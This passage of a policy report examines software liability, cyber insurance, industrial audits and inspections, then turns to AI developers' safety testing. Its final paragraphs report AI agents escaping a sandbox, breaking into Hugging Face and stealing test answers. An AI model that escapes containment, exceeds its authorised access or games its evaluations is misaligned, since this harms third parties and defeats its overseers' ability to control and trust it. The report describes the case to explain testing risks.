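The European Union instead makes software makers responsible for their products. Its Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements that companies must meet before and after they sell hardware or software with a network connection. Its new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation when a defective product harms them, and counts software as a product.

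| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| June 11, 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: rules for the bodies that will carry out independent assessments |
| September 11, 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| December 9, 2026 | Product Liability Directive: liability for products sold after this date, under each country's own legislation |
| December 11, 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining duties |

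Under the directive, an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker is outside the EU, the person can also claim against the importer and the maker's EU representative or, if there is neither, against the warehouse company that ships the product. The maker remains liable for harm caused by the lack of a security update it could have supplied, and an attacker's involvement does not reduce its liability. A court can presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm. Contract terms like CrowdStrike's cap can't limit these claims.

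The directive still leaves out much of the harm discussed above. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Delta's position can't. It covers death, injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that a person doesn't use professionally, such as family photos lost because a home storage device had an unpatched flaw. It does not cover purely financial losses or leaks of personal data, so someone whose medical records a criminal publishes would have to rely on the EU's privacy law.

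The Cyber Resilience Act protects business customers as well. Makers must sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must supply security updates, normally for at least five years. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But most makers will assess their own products and sign a declaration of conformity. The European Commission expected this to be true of about 90% of products, with stricter checks for products such as firewalls. The Act therefore relies heavily on attestation, as the abandoned American software rule did, though its penalties are larger and authorities can order a product off the market.

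The Act may also counter the American habit of not putting things in writing. It requires each maker to document a cybersecurity risk assessment and keep the technical file for at least ten years. In an American lawsuit such a file mostly helps the plaintiff, but a European regulator can penalize a company for not having one.

There is little evidence yet of what companies have changed. By early December 2026 the reporting duty had applied for less than three months, and no court had yet been able to apply the directive to a new product. The clearest sign of how companies might respond comes from carmakers, which had to meet separate cybersecurity rules for every new vehicle sold in the EU from July 2024. Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan there rather than redesign the car's aging electronics, but kept selling it elsewhere.

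## Cyber insurance and the spread of multi-factor login

Companies can buy insurance against many of the costs of a breach, including lawyers, notices to customers, settlements and sometimes the ransom. This insurance lowers the firm's own share of the harm, *s* in the first section's model, so the firm has less reason to prevent breaches (moral hazard). But the insurer loses money when a customer has a breach, so it has a better reason to check the customer's defenses than an assessor paid by that customer. Until about 2019 most insurers checked very little. After a wave of ransomware claims, they began to turn away customers who lacked particular controls, especially multi-factor login.

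### How insurers sell a policy

A company normally buys cyber cover through a broker, who approaches several insurers and earns a commission, usually a percentage of the premium. The company answers a questionnaire about its business, data and security, and an underwriter decides whether to offer cover and at what price. The policy sets the most the insurer will pay (the limit), the amount the company pays first (the deductible) and the losses the insurer won't cover (the exclusions). The insurer often doesn't look closely at the company's systems until the company files a claim after an attack.

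State-licensed insurers in the United States must file their policies, questionnaires and pricing formulas with the state. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examines 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. It compares 67 distinct policies, some of them from insurers' websites. The policies covered similar losses, including the insured company's own costs, such as investigating an attack and restoring data, and claims by other people. The exclusions varied more, and the most common ones, such as fraud by the insured company itself, had little to do with computers. Almost half of the policies excluded ransom and extortion, while about a third covered them.

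Insurers also supply lawyers and investigators after an attack. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, all of whom thought these services reduced losses. They also discuss Talesh, who studied insurers' conferences, webinars and marketing documents and concluded that organizations greatly appreciate the help, but accepted that the value of insurers' risk management services remained an open question. The evidence on both sides of the Atlantic thus comes largely from insurers. A quick recovery also limits the damage from a break-in but does not make the next one less likely.

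### Why prices mostly ignored security

The questionnaires gave underwriters little information about companies' security practices. Romanosky and colleagues found 34 distinct questionnaires, with a median of 26 questions. Insurers asked in detail about the number and type of records a company held, but less often about two-factor login, and only one asked about the security budget. They commonly asked whether the company had a security policy, but rarely what was in it. A company with a policy that nobody followed could truthfully answer yes, so underwriters could not detect policy–practice decoupling from the forms.

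The simplest policies, aimed at small businesses, charged every customer the same premium. In one example that Romanosky and colleagues presented at the Federal Trade Commission, the insurer assumed that a customer had a 0.20% yearly chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, so the expected loss was $99.60. To keep 35% of the premium after expected losses, the insurer charged $99.60 ÷ 0.65, or about $153.

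Other insurers began with a base rate that rose with the customer's revenue and multiplied it by factors for the deductible, the limit and the industry. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, worked through one such schedule for a retailer with revenue of $50 million, a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit:

$5,225 × 0.95 × 1 × 1 = $4,964

The retailer's security does not affect this calculation. Some insurers did add security factors. The table compares one of these factors, from a Californian insurer in Romanosky's material, with the revenue and industry factors in the retailer's schedule.

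| What the insurer considered | Range | Highest price compared with lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, from under $10 million to $100 million | $1,914 to $5,225 | 2.7 times |
| Hazard class, which depends on the type of business | 0.804 to 1.905 | 2.4 times |
| Whether the firm has a written security policy and reviews it yearly | 0.80 to 1.20 | 1.5 times |

The security factor would change the retailer's premium by at most $1,986 a year, and the firm could get the lower price with a document. Some formulas also had factors for security infrastructure and payment card controls, so consistently good answers could add up to a larger discount. But according to Woods and Moore, 45% of the pricing formulas in the filings left out information security entirely.

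One reason was a lack of data. Most companies had no duty to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers did not know how often attacks happened or what they cost. One insurer told its regulator that "Limitations of available data have constrained the traditional actuarial methods". Romanosky paraphrased another's explanation as "We're guessing." Others copied competitors' prices, and one borrowed its loss trend from fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage money on others' behalf.

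The other reason was competition. Brokers sent applicants to the insurers with the easiest application process, and for larger clients they pressed underwriters to replace the form with a meeting or phone call, where some questions went unanswered. Brokers who earn a percentage of the premium also have little reason to seek a cheaper policy with more security conditions. Any insurer that asked harder questions alone would have lost customers. Several underwriters told Woods and Moore that they wanted a market with less cover on offer, so that they could ask such questions.

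Woods and Moore also doubted that discounts could ever change much. Most controls cost far more than the premium they save. An insurer covers only part of a firm's losses, so a control usually benefits the firm more than the insurer. A rational firm would therefore already have bought any control that was worth its price. They compared the discounts to cheap student tickets at cinemas, which reward people for being students but hardly persuade anyone to enroll. The main counterargument is that one firm's security also protects other customers of the same insurer, so the insurer could gain more than the firm. None of the nine underwriters mentioned this.

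### Ransomware ends the easy terms

In early 2018 cyber insurance was cheap and plentiful. Nearly 89% of brokers in a survey cited in CISA's assessment of the market reported that premiums were flat or falling. Criminals then began using ransomware more, encrypting victims' files until they paid. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a huge and unexpected rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, after which insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

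Demand for cover was rising at the same time. The share of one global broker's clients who bought it grew from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020, according to GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2021). Insurers lowered the limits they offered to high-risk sectors, and some organizations could hardly find cover at any price.

Marsh, one of the largest insurance brokers, listed 12 controls that its clients should have, including multi-factor login, tested backups, staff training, prompt security updates and software that detects intruders on individual computers. A company that lacked any of the 12 was more likely to be refused cover. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by Marsh's parent company, Marsh McLennan, called them a minimum requirement of cyber insurers. The emphasis on multi-factor login made sense because attackers often use a stolen password to enter through remote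 access systems.

Insurers had in effect stopped offering a small discount for good security and started refusing to sell without it. The retailer in the example would find losing $1,986 a nuisance, but without a policy it could face a loss that would close it. The card companies have always had similar power, since a shop that ignores their rules can lose the ability to take cards. Woods and Moore had pointed out in 2019 that the card companies avoided a race to the lowest standard by writing one standard together, and that insurers who did the same would probably break competition law. Ransomware losses, and brokers who circulated a common list, seem to have pushed many insurers toward similar demands without a formal agreement.

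### Did more companies adopt multi-factor login?

Insurers' demands for multi-factor login probably increased its use, but no insurer or broker seems to have published the share of customers who had it before and after the demands began. Insurers should have this data, because customers answer similar questions at every renewal. Marsh McLennan published the share of companies using each of ten controls, ranging from 96% for software that enforces secure settings to 24% for fixing high-severity flaws within a week, but it gave no share for multi-factor login and no earlier year for comparison.

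Even the renewal forms would show only what customers told their insurers. Once companies could lose their cover by answering "no", some of the increase in "yes" answers would come from companies that had changed nothing, or just enough to defend the answer. The same problem affects defense contractors' self-scores, which rose as the consequences of a low score grew.

In the British government's 2025/2026 survey, several years after insurers tightened their terms, about half of businesses still did not require multi-factor login, the control insurers wanted most. Many of those businesses may never have applied for cyber insurance, and figures for businesses in general don't separate insured firms from the rest.

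### What the claims data show

Romanosky (2022) wrote in *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance* that insurers were still demanding controls without knowing which ones reduced risk most. He suggested combining customers' application answers with their later claims. Marsh McLennan's report did something close to this the following year. It matched companies' answers to its security questionnaire with claims by American clients from November 2020 to November 2021, and also counted notices of incidents that led to no insured loss. For each question, the analysts divided the share of companies answering "no" that had an event by the share of companies answering "yes" that had one. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have had an event.

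| Practice the company reported | Ratio | Companies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Software enforces secure settings across systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Restricts administrator rights on employees' computers with a dedicated tool | 2.92 | 35% |
| Uses advanced security software on individual computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Aims to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Multi-factor login for all remote access | 1.25 | not given |
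| Multi-factor login for all administrator accounts | 0.85 | not given |
| Multi-factor login for the most critical data or systems | 0.84 | not given |
| All three kinds of multi-factor login | 1.44 | not given |

No single question about multi-factor login was strongly related to claims. Companies that required it for administrator accounts had events about 18% more often than companies that did not, which Marsh McLennan interpreted as no discernible effect. Companies that required it in all three places had events about 31% less often. The firm concluded that multi-factor login works when a company uses it everywhere that matters. This is plausible because an attacker with a stolen password will look for a login that doesn't require a second factor.

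Scott Stransky, who leads the firm's cyber risk analysis, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies use multi-factor authentication (MFA) on only some systems "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA". If so, the insurers' question led to some means–ends decoupling, in which companies met the requirement as worded but left other systems unprotected.

The study can't show that the controls caused the difference. A company that requires multi-factor login everywhere probably does other things well, and the analysts analyzed each question without adjusting for the others. Companies may also have adopted a control because they had already been attacked, or because their business attracts attackers, and either would help explain ratios below 1. The report doesn't give the number of companies or margins of error, so the gap between 0.85 and 1.44 could be partly due to chance.

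Other weaknesses would make multi-factor login look less useful than it is. If some companies falsely answered "yes", their claims would raise the event rate of the group counted as protected. The claims also include incidents that no login rule could prevent, so the effect on password attacks alone could be much larger than 31%.

The highest ratio, 5.58 for enforcing secure settings, needs the most caution. Marsh McLennan reported that 9.6% of companies had an event during the year. If that rate applies to the companies that answered this question, about 8% of those with the control had an event, compared with about 45% of those without it. But only 4% of companies lacked the control. Companies without such a common control are likely to be badly run in other ways too, and the sample may have included very few of them.

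Marsh McLennan earns money from selling insurance and advice, so it benefits if clients believe that its recommended controls work. However, it also reported that multi-factor login performed worse than insurers' emphasis on it implied, a finding that may have hurt its marketing. The trade site TechIntelPro reported that a later analysis by the firm found that methods resistant to phishing, such as a physical security key, made a breach 9% less likely than standard multi-factor login did. Phishing is tricking people into giving away their login details, and some attackers now trick them into giving away the one-time code as well.

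### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS) is an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, with about 150 employees. In March 2022 its president signed an application for cyber insurance and a separate attestation about multi-factor login. Travelers, a large American insurer, issued a policy with a $1 million limit that began on April 4. In May criminals attacked ICS with ransomware, apparently for the second time in two years, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022).

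Travelers investigated the claim, refused to pay and sued on July 6. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reported that Travelers said it would not have issued the policy had it known the truth about ICS's logins. Travelers alleged that ICS used multi-factor login only to protect its firewall, the device that filters traffic into its network, and not its server. If so, ICS had the kind of partial protection that appears to do little good, based on Marsh McLennan's figures.

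The case ended seven weeks later, on August 26, when the two sides asked the court to declare the policy void from the beginning, with no cover for past, present or future claims (Insurance Journal, 2022). Each side paid its own costs. No judge ruled on whether the answer was false or whether ICS knew it was, and its president may have believed that protecting the firewall was enough to answer yes. Insurers can still cite the case as one in which a customer gave up a $1 million policy rather than defend its answer in court.

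An earlier dispute had changed insurers' habits much less. Columbia Casualty denied cover to Cottage Health System, a hospital operator, because it used factory default settings and software too old to receive updates, although its application had described better security. Woods and Moore wrote that this was the first such case, and that many people thought the hospital should have had the terms that allowed the denial removed before signing the contract. Insurers also worried that customers would stop buying a product that didn't pay claims.

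In the model, the threat of a voided policy makes the firm bear the insured share of the harm again, but only if its answers were false. Woods, Moore and Simpson inferred from insurance prices that a retailer with revenue of $50 million has a 2.3% yearly chance of a cyber liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. If every such loss used up a $1 million limit, and the insurer always caught a false answer, lying would cost the retailer roughly $23,000 a year on average. That is probably enough to justify multi-factor login, which many companies can switch on in software they already have. It is much less likely to justify security staff who watch the network day and night.

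An insurer that can void a policy after a claim has less reason to check the applicant's answers before selling it. If the insurer does void the policy, people harmed by the breach lose a source of compensation, even though they had no part in the application.

Travelers had a similar gap. In April 2021, eleven months before ICS signed the attestation, hackers used stolen credentials to enter a Travelers website for insurance agents and obtained the driver's license numbers of about 4,000 New Yorkers. The site required a password but not multi-factor login, according to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Insurance Companies Face $11.3 Million in Fines Due to Cybersecurity Failures*. New York's financial regulator fined Travelers and another insurer, GEICO. Travelers was about to require multi-factor login of its customers, so it evidently understood why it mattered, but it had not applied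 it everywhere either.

### Whether insurers have improved security

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers have done much to reduce their customers' risk. Most insurers still rely on questionnaires, which miss technical details such as where and how a company has set up multi-factor login. Insurers could send experts, but brokers and clients resist intrusive checks, and an insurer that insists on them can lose the sale. Without good measurements of security, insurers still set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security saves little on its premium. Insurers also lack good evidence about which controls work, partly because the lawyers they provide after a breach discourage written findings.

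The Travelers case supports this account, because a few questions about the server might have revealed the problem before Travelers sold the policy. The argument is weakest in treating price as the main incentive. Even when premiums depend entirely on revenue and industry, an insurer can change behavior by refusing to insure companies without multi-factor login.

Woods has become more optimistic since the 2019 paper. In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, Woods argues that the market rewarded insurers with the lowest standards for two decades, until ransomware made room for insurers who can price risk accurately and push customers toward better security. Some insurers now scan customers' internet-facing systems for weaknesses, so they don't have to rely entirely on what customers report. Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* compared thousands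 of organizations that had suffered incidents with others that had not, and found a statistically significant correlation between incidents and security data from Bitsight, a company that rates organizations from the outside. Bitsight benefits from that result, and the correlation doesn't show that scanning prevents incidents.

Scans by insurers could work better than the payment card scans that Rahaman and colleagues tested, because an insurer that overlooks an open database may have to pay for the consequences, while a shop wants its scanning vendor to pass it. But both kinds of scan have the same technical limits. An outside scan can find a remote login page exposed to the internet, but usually can't tell whether an administrator inside the network needs a second proof of identity. Marsh McLennan's results suggest that this internal protection is part of what makes multi-factor login effective,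 but an insurer would usually need access to the customer's systems to check it.

Ransomware also did not remove the pressures that kept checks light. Insurers asked harder questions when cover was scarce. When new insurers enter the market and prices fall, brokers can again take clients to whoever asks least. A shared list of minimum controls should slow this down, because an insurer that drops multi-factor login from its form knows it will attract the applicants whom others have refused. But keeping a question on a form takes little effort, so insurers are more likely to relax how carefully they check the answers. The list could therefore survive a period of low prices while becoming less useful.

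Insurers were one of several pressures that spread multi-factor login. Defense contractors had been required to use it since the end of 2017, regulators punished firms that lacked it, and companies that saw ransomware shut down a competitor had their own reasons to adopt it. The pandemic also sent many employees home to work through remote connections. Insurers changed their terms around the same time, so a rise in adoption after 2020 would not by itself show that they caused it.

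Software platforms have also begun to require multi-factor login. Microsoft and Snowflake set deadlines for 2024 and 2025, too late to explain adoption in 2020–22, when insurers were probably the stronger influence on companies that wanted cover. Such deadlines are likely to matter more for small firms. CISA cited a 2017 estimate that fewer than 5% of small and medium businesses bought cyber insurance, and although more have bought it since, many firms that never see an insurer's questionnaire use Microsoft's software. A platform can also refuse any login that lacks the second proof, so it doesn't have to ask whether its customers use multi-factor login. But it can do this only for its own service, and a company may still have an old server that accepts a password alone.

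## Chemical plants and workplaces: trials of audits and inspections

Most studies of security rules lack a reliable measure of harm, and few can compare firms that faced a rule with similar firms that did not. Studies of factories often have both a reliable measure and a comparison group. A technician can measure the pollution in a plant's wastewater, and a workplace injury usually produces a medical bill. In two cases, in the Indian state of Gujarat and in California, a lottery decided which sites would face a particular check. This made the two groups similar on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the check.

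### Responsible Care

The longest-studied program, Responsible Care, did not choose its participants at random. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

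The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not require specific results. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a firm could comply by using less office paper. Each firm's chief executive signed a self-assessment every year and sent it to the association. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the first section's model, *q* and *F* were both close to zero.

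King and Lenox set out two predictions. Members might improve faster than other firms because their peers would shame the laggards and share useful methods. Or they might improve more slowly, because membership made careful and careless firms look alike to outsiders. To find out, the researchers used the reports on toxic releases that American plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They had data on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, and calculated each plant's emissions in a year as

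*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

where *e*ᵢ is the number of pounds of chemical *i* released and *w*ᵢ is a weight for its toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with the emissions they would expect from a plant of its size in its line of business.

The firms that joined were dirtier than similar firms that stayed out, and from 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly 50%, so members did clean up, but they kept to their earlier pace while other firms sped up. When the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The study is good evidence that the program did not speed up improvement and weaker evidence that it slowed improvement.

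The effect of membership is also hard to separate from the kind of firm that joins. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to isolate it using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with an average decline of 4% a year across all plants.

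The size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier manuscript, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average effect on pollution per employee, but some methods showed increases of 7–9% in air pollution. The method assumes that a company doesn't transfer cleaner technology between plants. But neither version found that members reduced pollution more than comparable firms did.

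The program may still have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, examined 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital. Member plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. After adjusting for the kind of firm that joins, the researchers estimated that the program prevented about three accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69% reduction.

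That estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. It implies that without the program, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times the rate at other plants. The researchers valued the avoided damage at $180 million to $800 million a year. They assumed $26 million per accident, so the lower figure corresponds to only about 0.7 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

Their explanation for the difference between accidents and pollution is persuasive even if the numbers are rough. An explosion damages the company's own plant and raises its liability and insurance costs, and managers can reduce the risk by paying closer attention to safety. Cutting emissions often takes new equipment and mostly benefits the neighbors. In the model, *s* is high and *c* is low for accidents, so a company has reason to act even if nobody checks.

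### After certification became compulsory

When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the study's finding of slow progress, the program's defenders replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. The association had decided to have independent auditors certify its members. According to Quality Digest, it did so because outside support for the program was weak, members' performance had leveled off in some areas, and government regulation had caught up. In 1988, 87% of the program went beyond what the law required, but by 2002 only 25% did.

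The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. In an early draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) expected members to improve more than other firms. The published study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

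The most likely reason is that the auditors did not check emissions. They certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, so a plant with high emissions could pass. This is means–ends decoupling, and a stricter auditor would not have fixed it. Certification may also have added little because it overlapped with the law. The accident result is the weaker of the two, because serious accidents are so rare that a study of this size could miss a real improvement.

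The association still publishes members' safety figures, and BIC Magazine's *Responsible Care companies deliver third consecutive year of record low employee safety* reports one such announcement. Comparing members with their own past can't show what the program achieved, since in King and Lenox's data members improved, but other firms improved faster.

### The Gujarat auditor experiment

Industrial plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the same problem found in certification and the payment card scheme. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. An auditor could lose its license for a false report, and the regulator could close a plant that filed none. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party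 Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities and selected 233 at random for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

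1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks and at the same outlet or chimney.
4. In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

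The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with the engineers' under both systems.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
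| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' soot and dust readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Few of the auditors' false readings were very low, probably because a plant that barely complies attracts little attention.

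Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned to. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones. Some false reporting continued, since even assigned auditors reported far more soot and dust readings just below the limit than the engineers did.

About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it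 was less than one and a half times the limit, so a slightly dirty plant risked little from a truthful report.

The average reduction in pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. Part of it comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They had evidence that those readings were real, including the plants' past violations. They roughly estimated the benefit at $7,300 per plant, against costs of $1,300.

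The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side for a good report. Repeat measurements would do less if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would still win business.

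The regulator's leaders approved the new system in 2012 but did not introduce it until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organization that funds evaluations of development programs. The same researchers ran another trial in which the regulator inspected some plants more often. In their summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, they describe this as costly because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

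### Random safety inspections in California

Government inspectors don't depend on the firm's business, so they avoid the conflict of interest that spoiled Gujarat's old audits. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) tested whether their visits prevent harm. It compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

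David Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the comparison group. Workers' compensation is the insurance that pays for injured employees' treatment and lost wages. The researchers found no reduction in employment, wages, sales or credit ratings, and inspected firms were no less likely to stay in business.

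An inspection could reduce the number of recorded injuries merely by making managers reluctant to record them, but the fall in compensation costs is evidence against this. Serious injuries account for much of the cost and are hard to hide, so a firm that only stopped recording cuts and sprains would report fewer injuries but have nearly the same costs. With 409 pairs of workplaces, the study may have missed a small loss of jobs, though a large loss is unlikely.

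These results contrast with those of certification under Responsible Care. Safety inspectors look at the workplace itself and can order a firm to correct a hazard, whereas the chemical industry's auditors looked at how a company managed its goals. The comparison is only suggestive, since inspections and audits covered different firms and different harms.

### When firms keep promises to police themselves

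Some firms promise regulators that they will find and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied such promises at American industrial sites subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Firms were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the firms had promised without an explicit threat of penalties. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

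Close monitoring and a specific threat are different pressures, which may explain why the first two findings seem to conflict. A firm that volunteers while regulators are watching the whole industry may already intend to improve, while one that promises under threat of a penalty may only want to avoid it. Because firms chose whether to make the promise, the study can't fully separate the effect of monitoring from differences between the firms that volunteered and those that didn't. Still, it suggests that self-policing works worst for the firms that most need to change.

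The nuclear power industry offers a more successful case. It created an institute to inspect its members' plants, backed by a government regulator. Twice the institute gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research crediting the institute with reducing the risk of accidents, but they note that it had few members and that regulation limited competition among them. The institute also had a strong interest in every member's safety, since one serious accident could turn the public against all of them.

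Andrew King drew a similar conclusion from a wider set of programs. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he believes that effective programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and have an impartial party check compliance. Even an industry's desire to protect its reputation can be a weak motive, because a trade association may find it easier to improve public opinion than to improve its members' plants.

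### Harms that are rare or hard to measure

The Gujarat reform worked partly because someone could return to the same pipe within two weeks, take another sample and compare the results. Many safety assessments don't produce a measurement that can be checked this way. Two competent assessors may disagree about whether a company's security is adequate, and a payment system can't reward accuracy if nobody knows the right answer. Assessors could still be assigned at random and paid centrally, but the experiment never tested those measures without the repeat measurements.

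The trial's findings about incentives probably apply more widely. Auditors distorted their reports even though an engineer with the right equipment could have exposed them, so they would have less to fear where the truth is harder to establish. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other industries or countries. For instance, in a market with only a few large assessment firms, each has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues doubt that concern for reputation is enough without government oversight, given how American credit rating agencies performed before the financial crisis.

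Accurate reports also changed behavior only because the regulator acted on them. The Navy kept paying LOGZONE after the government's own assessors had found LOGZONE's security poor, so better assessors would not have stopped the payments.

Rare harms pose a different problem because studying them takes a lot of data. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single firm. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data included 304 accidents in 23,780 plant-years (one plant observed for one year), a rate of about 1.3%. At that rate, a researcher who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a safety measure that halved the risk would need roughly 3,600 plant-years with the measure and 3,600 without it. If accidents were ten times rarer, the researcher would need about ten times as many plant-years. If a harm has never happened,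 comparing firms cannot show whether a safety measure makes it less likely.

Researchers can study precautions instead of accidents, as California's inspectors do when they look for hazards before anyone gets hurt. This works well when people know which precautions prevent the harm. Inspectors have learned a great deal about falls and unguarded machines from past workplace injuries. With an unfamiliar harm, an inspector may enforce the wrong precautions, and the lack of accidents will not reveal the mistake.

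Testing the assessors themselves is easier because it doesn't require an accident or a natural measure of harm. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Rahman (2012) that an employer can secretly change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. Rahaman and colleagues did much the same with their test shop. A regulator could plant faults in a test system, assign assessors at random and pay them according to how many they found. The main limitation is that assessors would learn to look for the kinds of faults the regulator knows how to plant.

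## AI developers' testing commitments and the laws that followed

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, want to prevent some harms that have never happened, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's help. Workplace inspectors can use records of past injuries, but developers have no such records for these harms, so they test their models for dangerous abilities, harmful behavior and weak safeguards. Since 2023 many have promised to do this before releasing a model. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish how they test and to follow the practices they publish.

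### What testing involves

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could help a criminal do. For example, a tester might have the model try to break into a copy of a company's network, then record how far it gets. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards first, because an attacker may find a way around them. An alignment test checks whether the model misbehaves when it has the chance, for example by lying about its work or going beyond the task its user authorized. In red-teaming, people try to get the finished product to give help that it should refuse.

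The tests themselves can be dangerous. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested the hacking ability of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block risky requests and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, 2026. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible.

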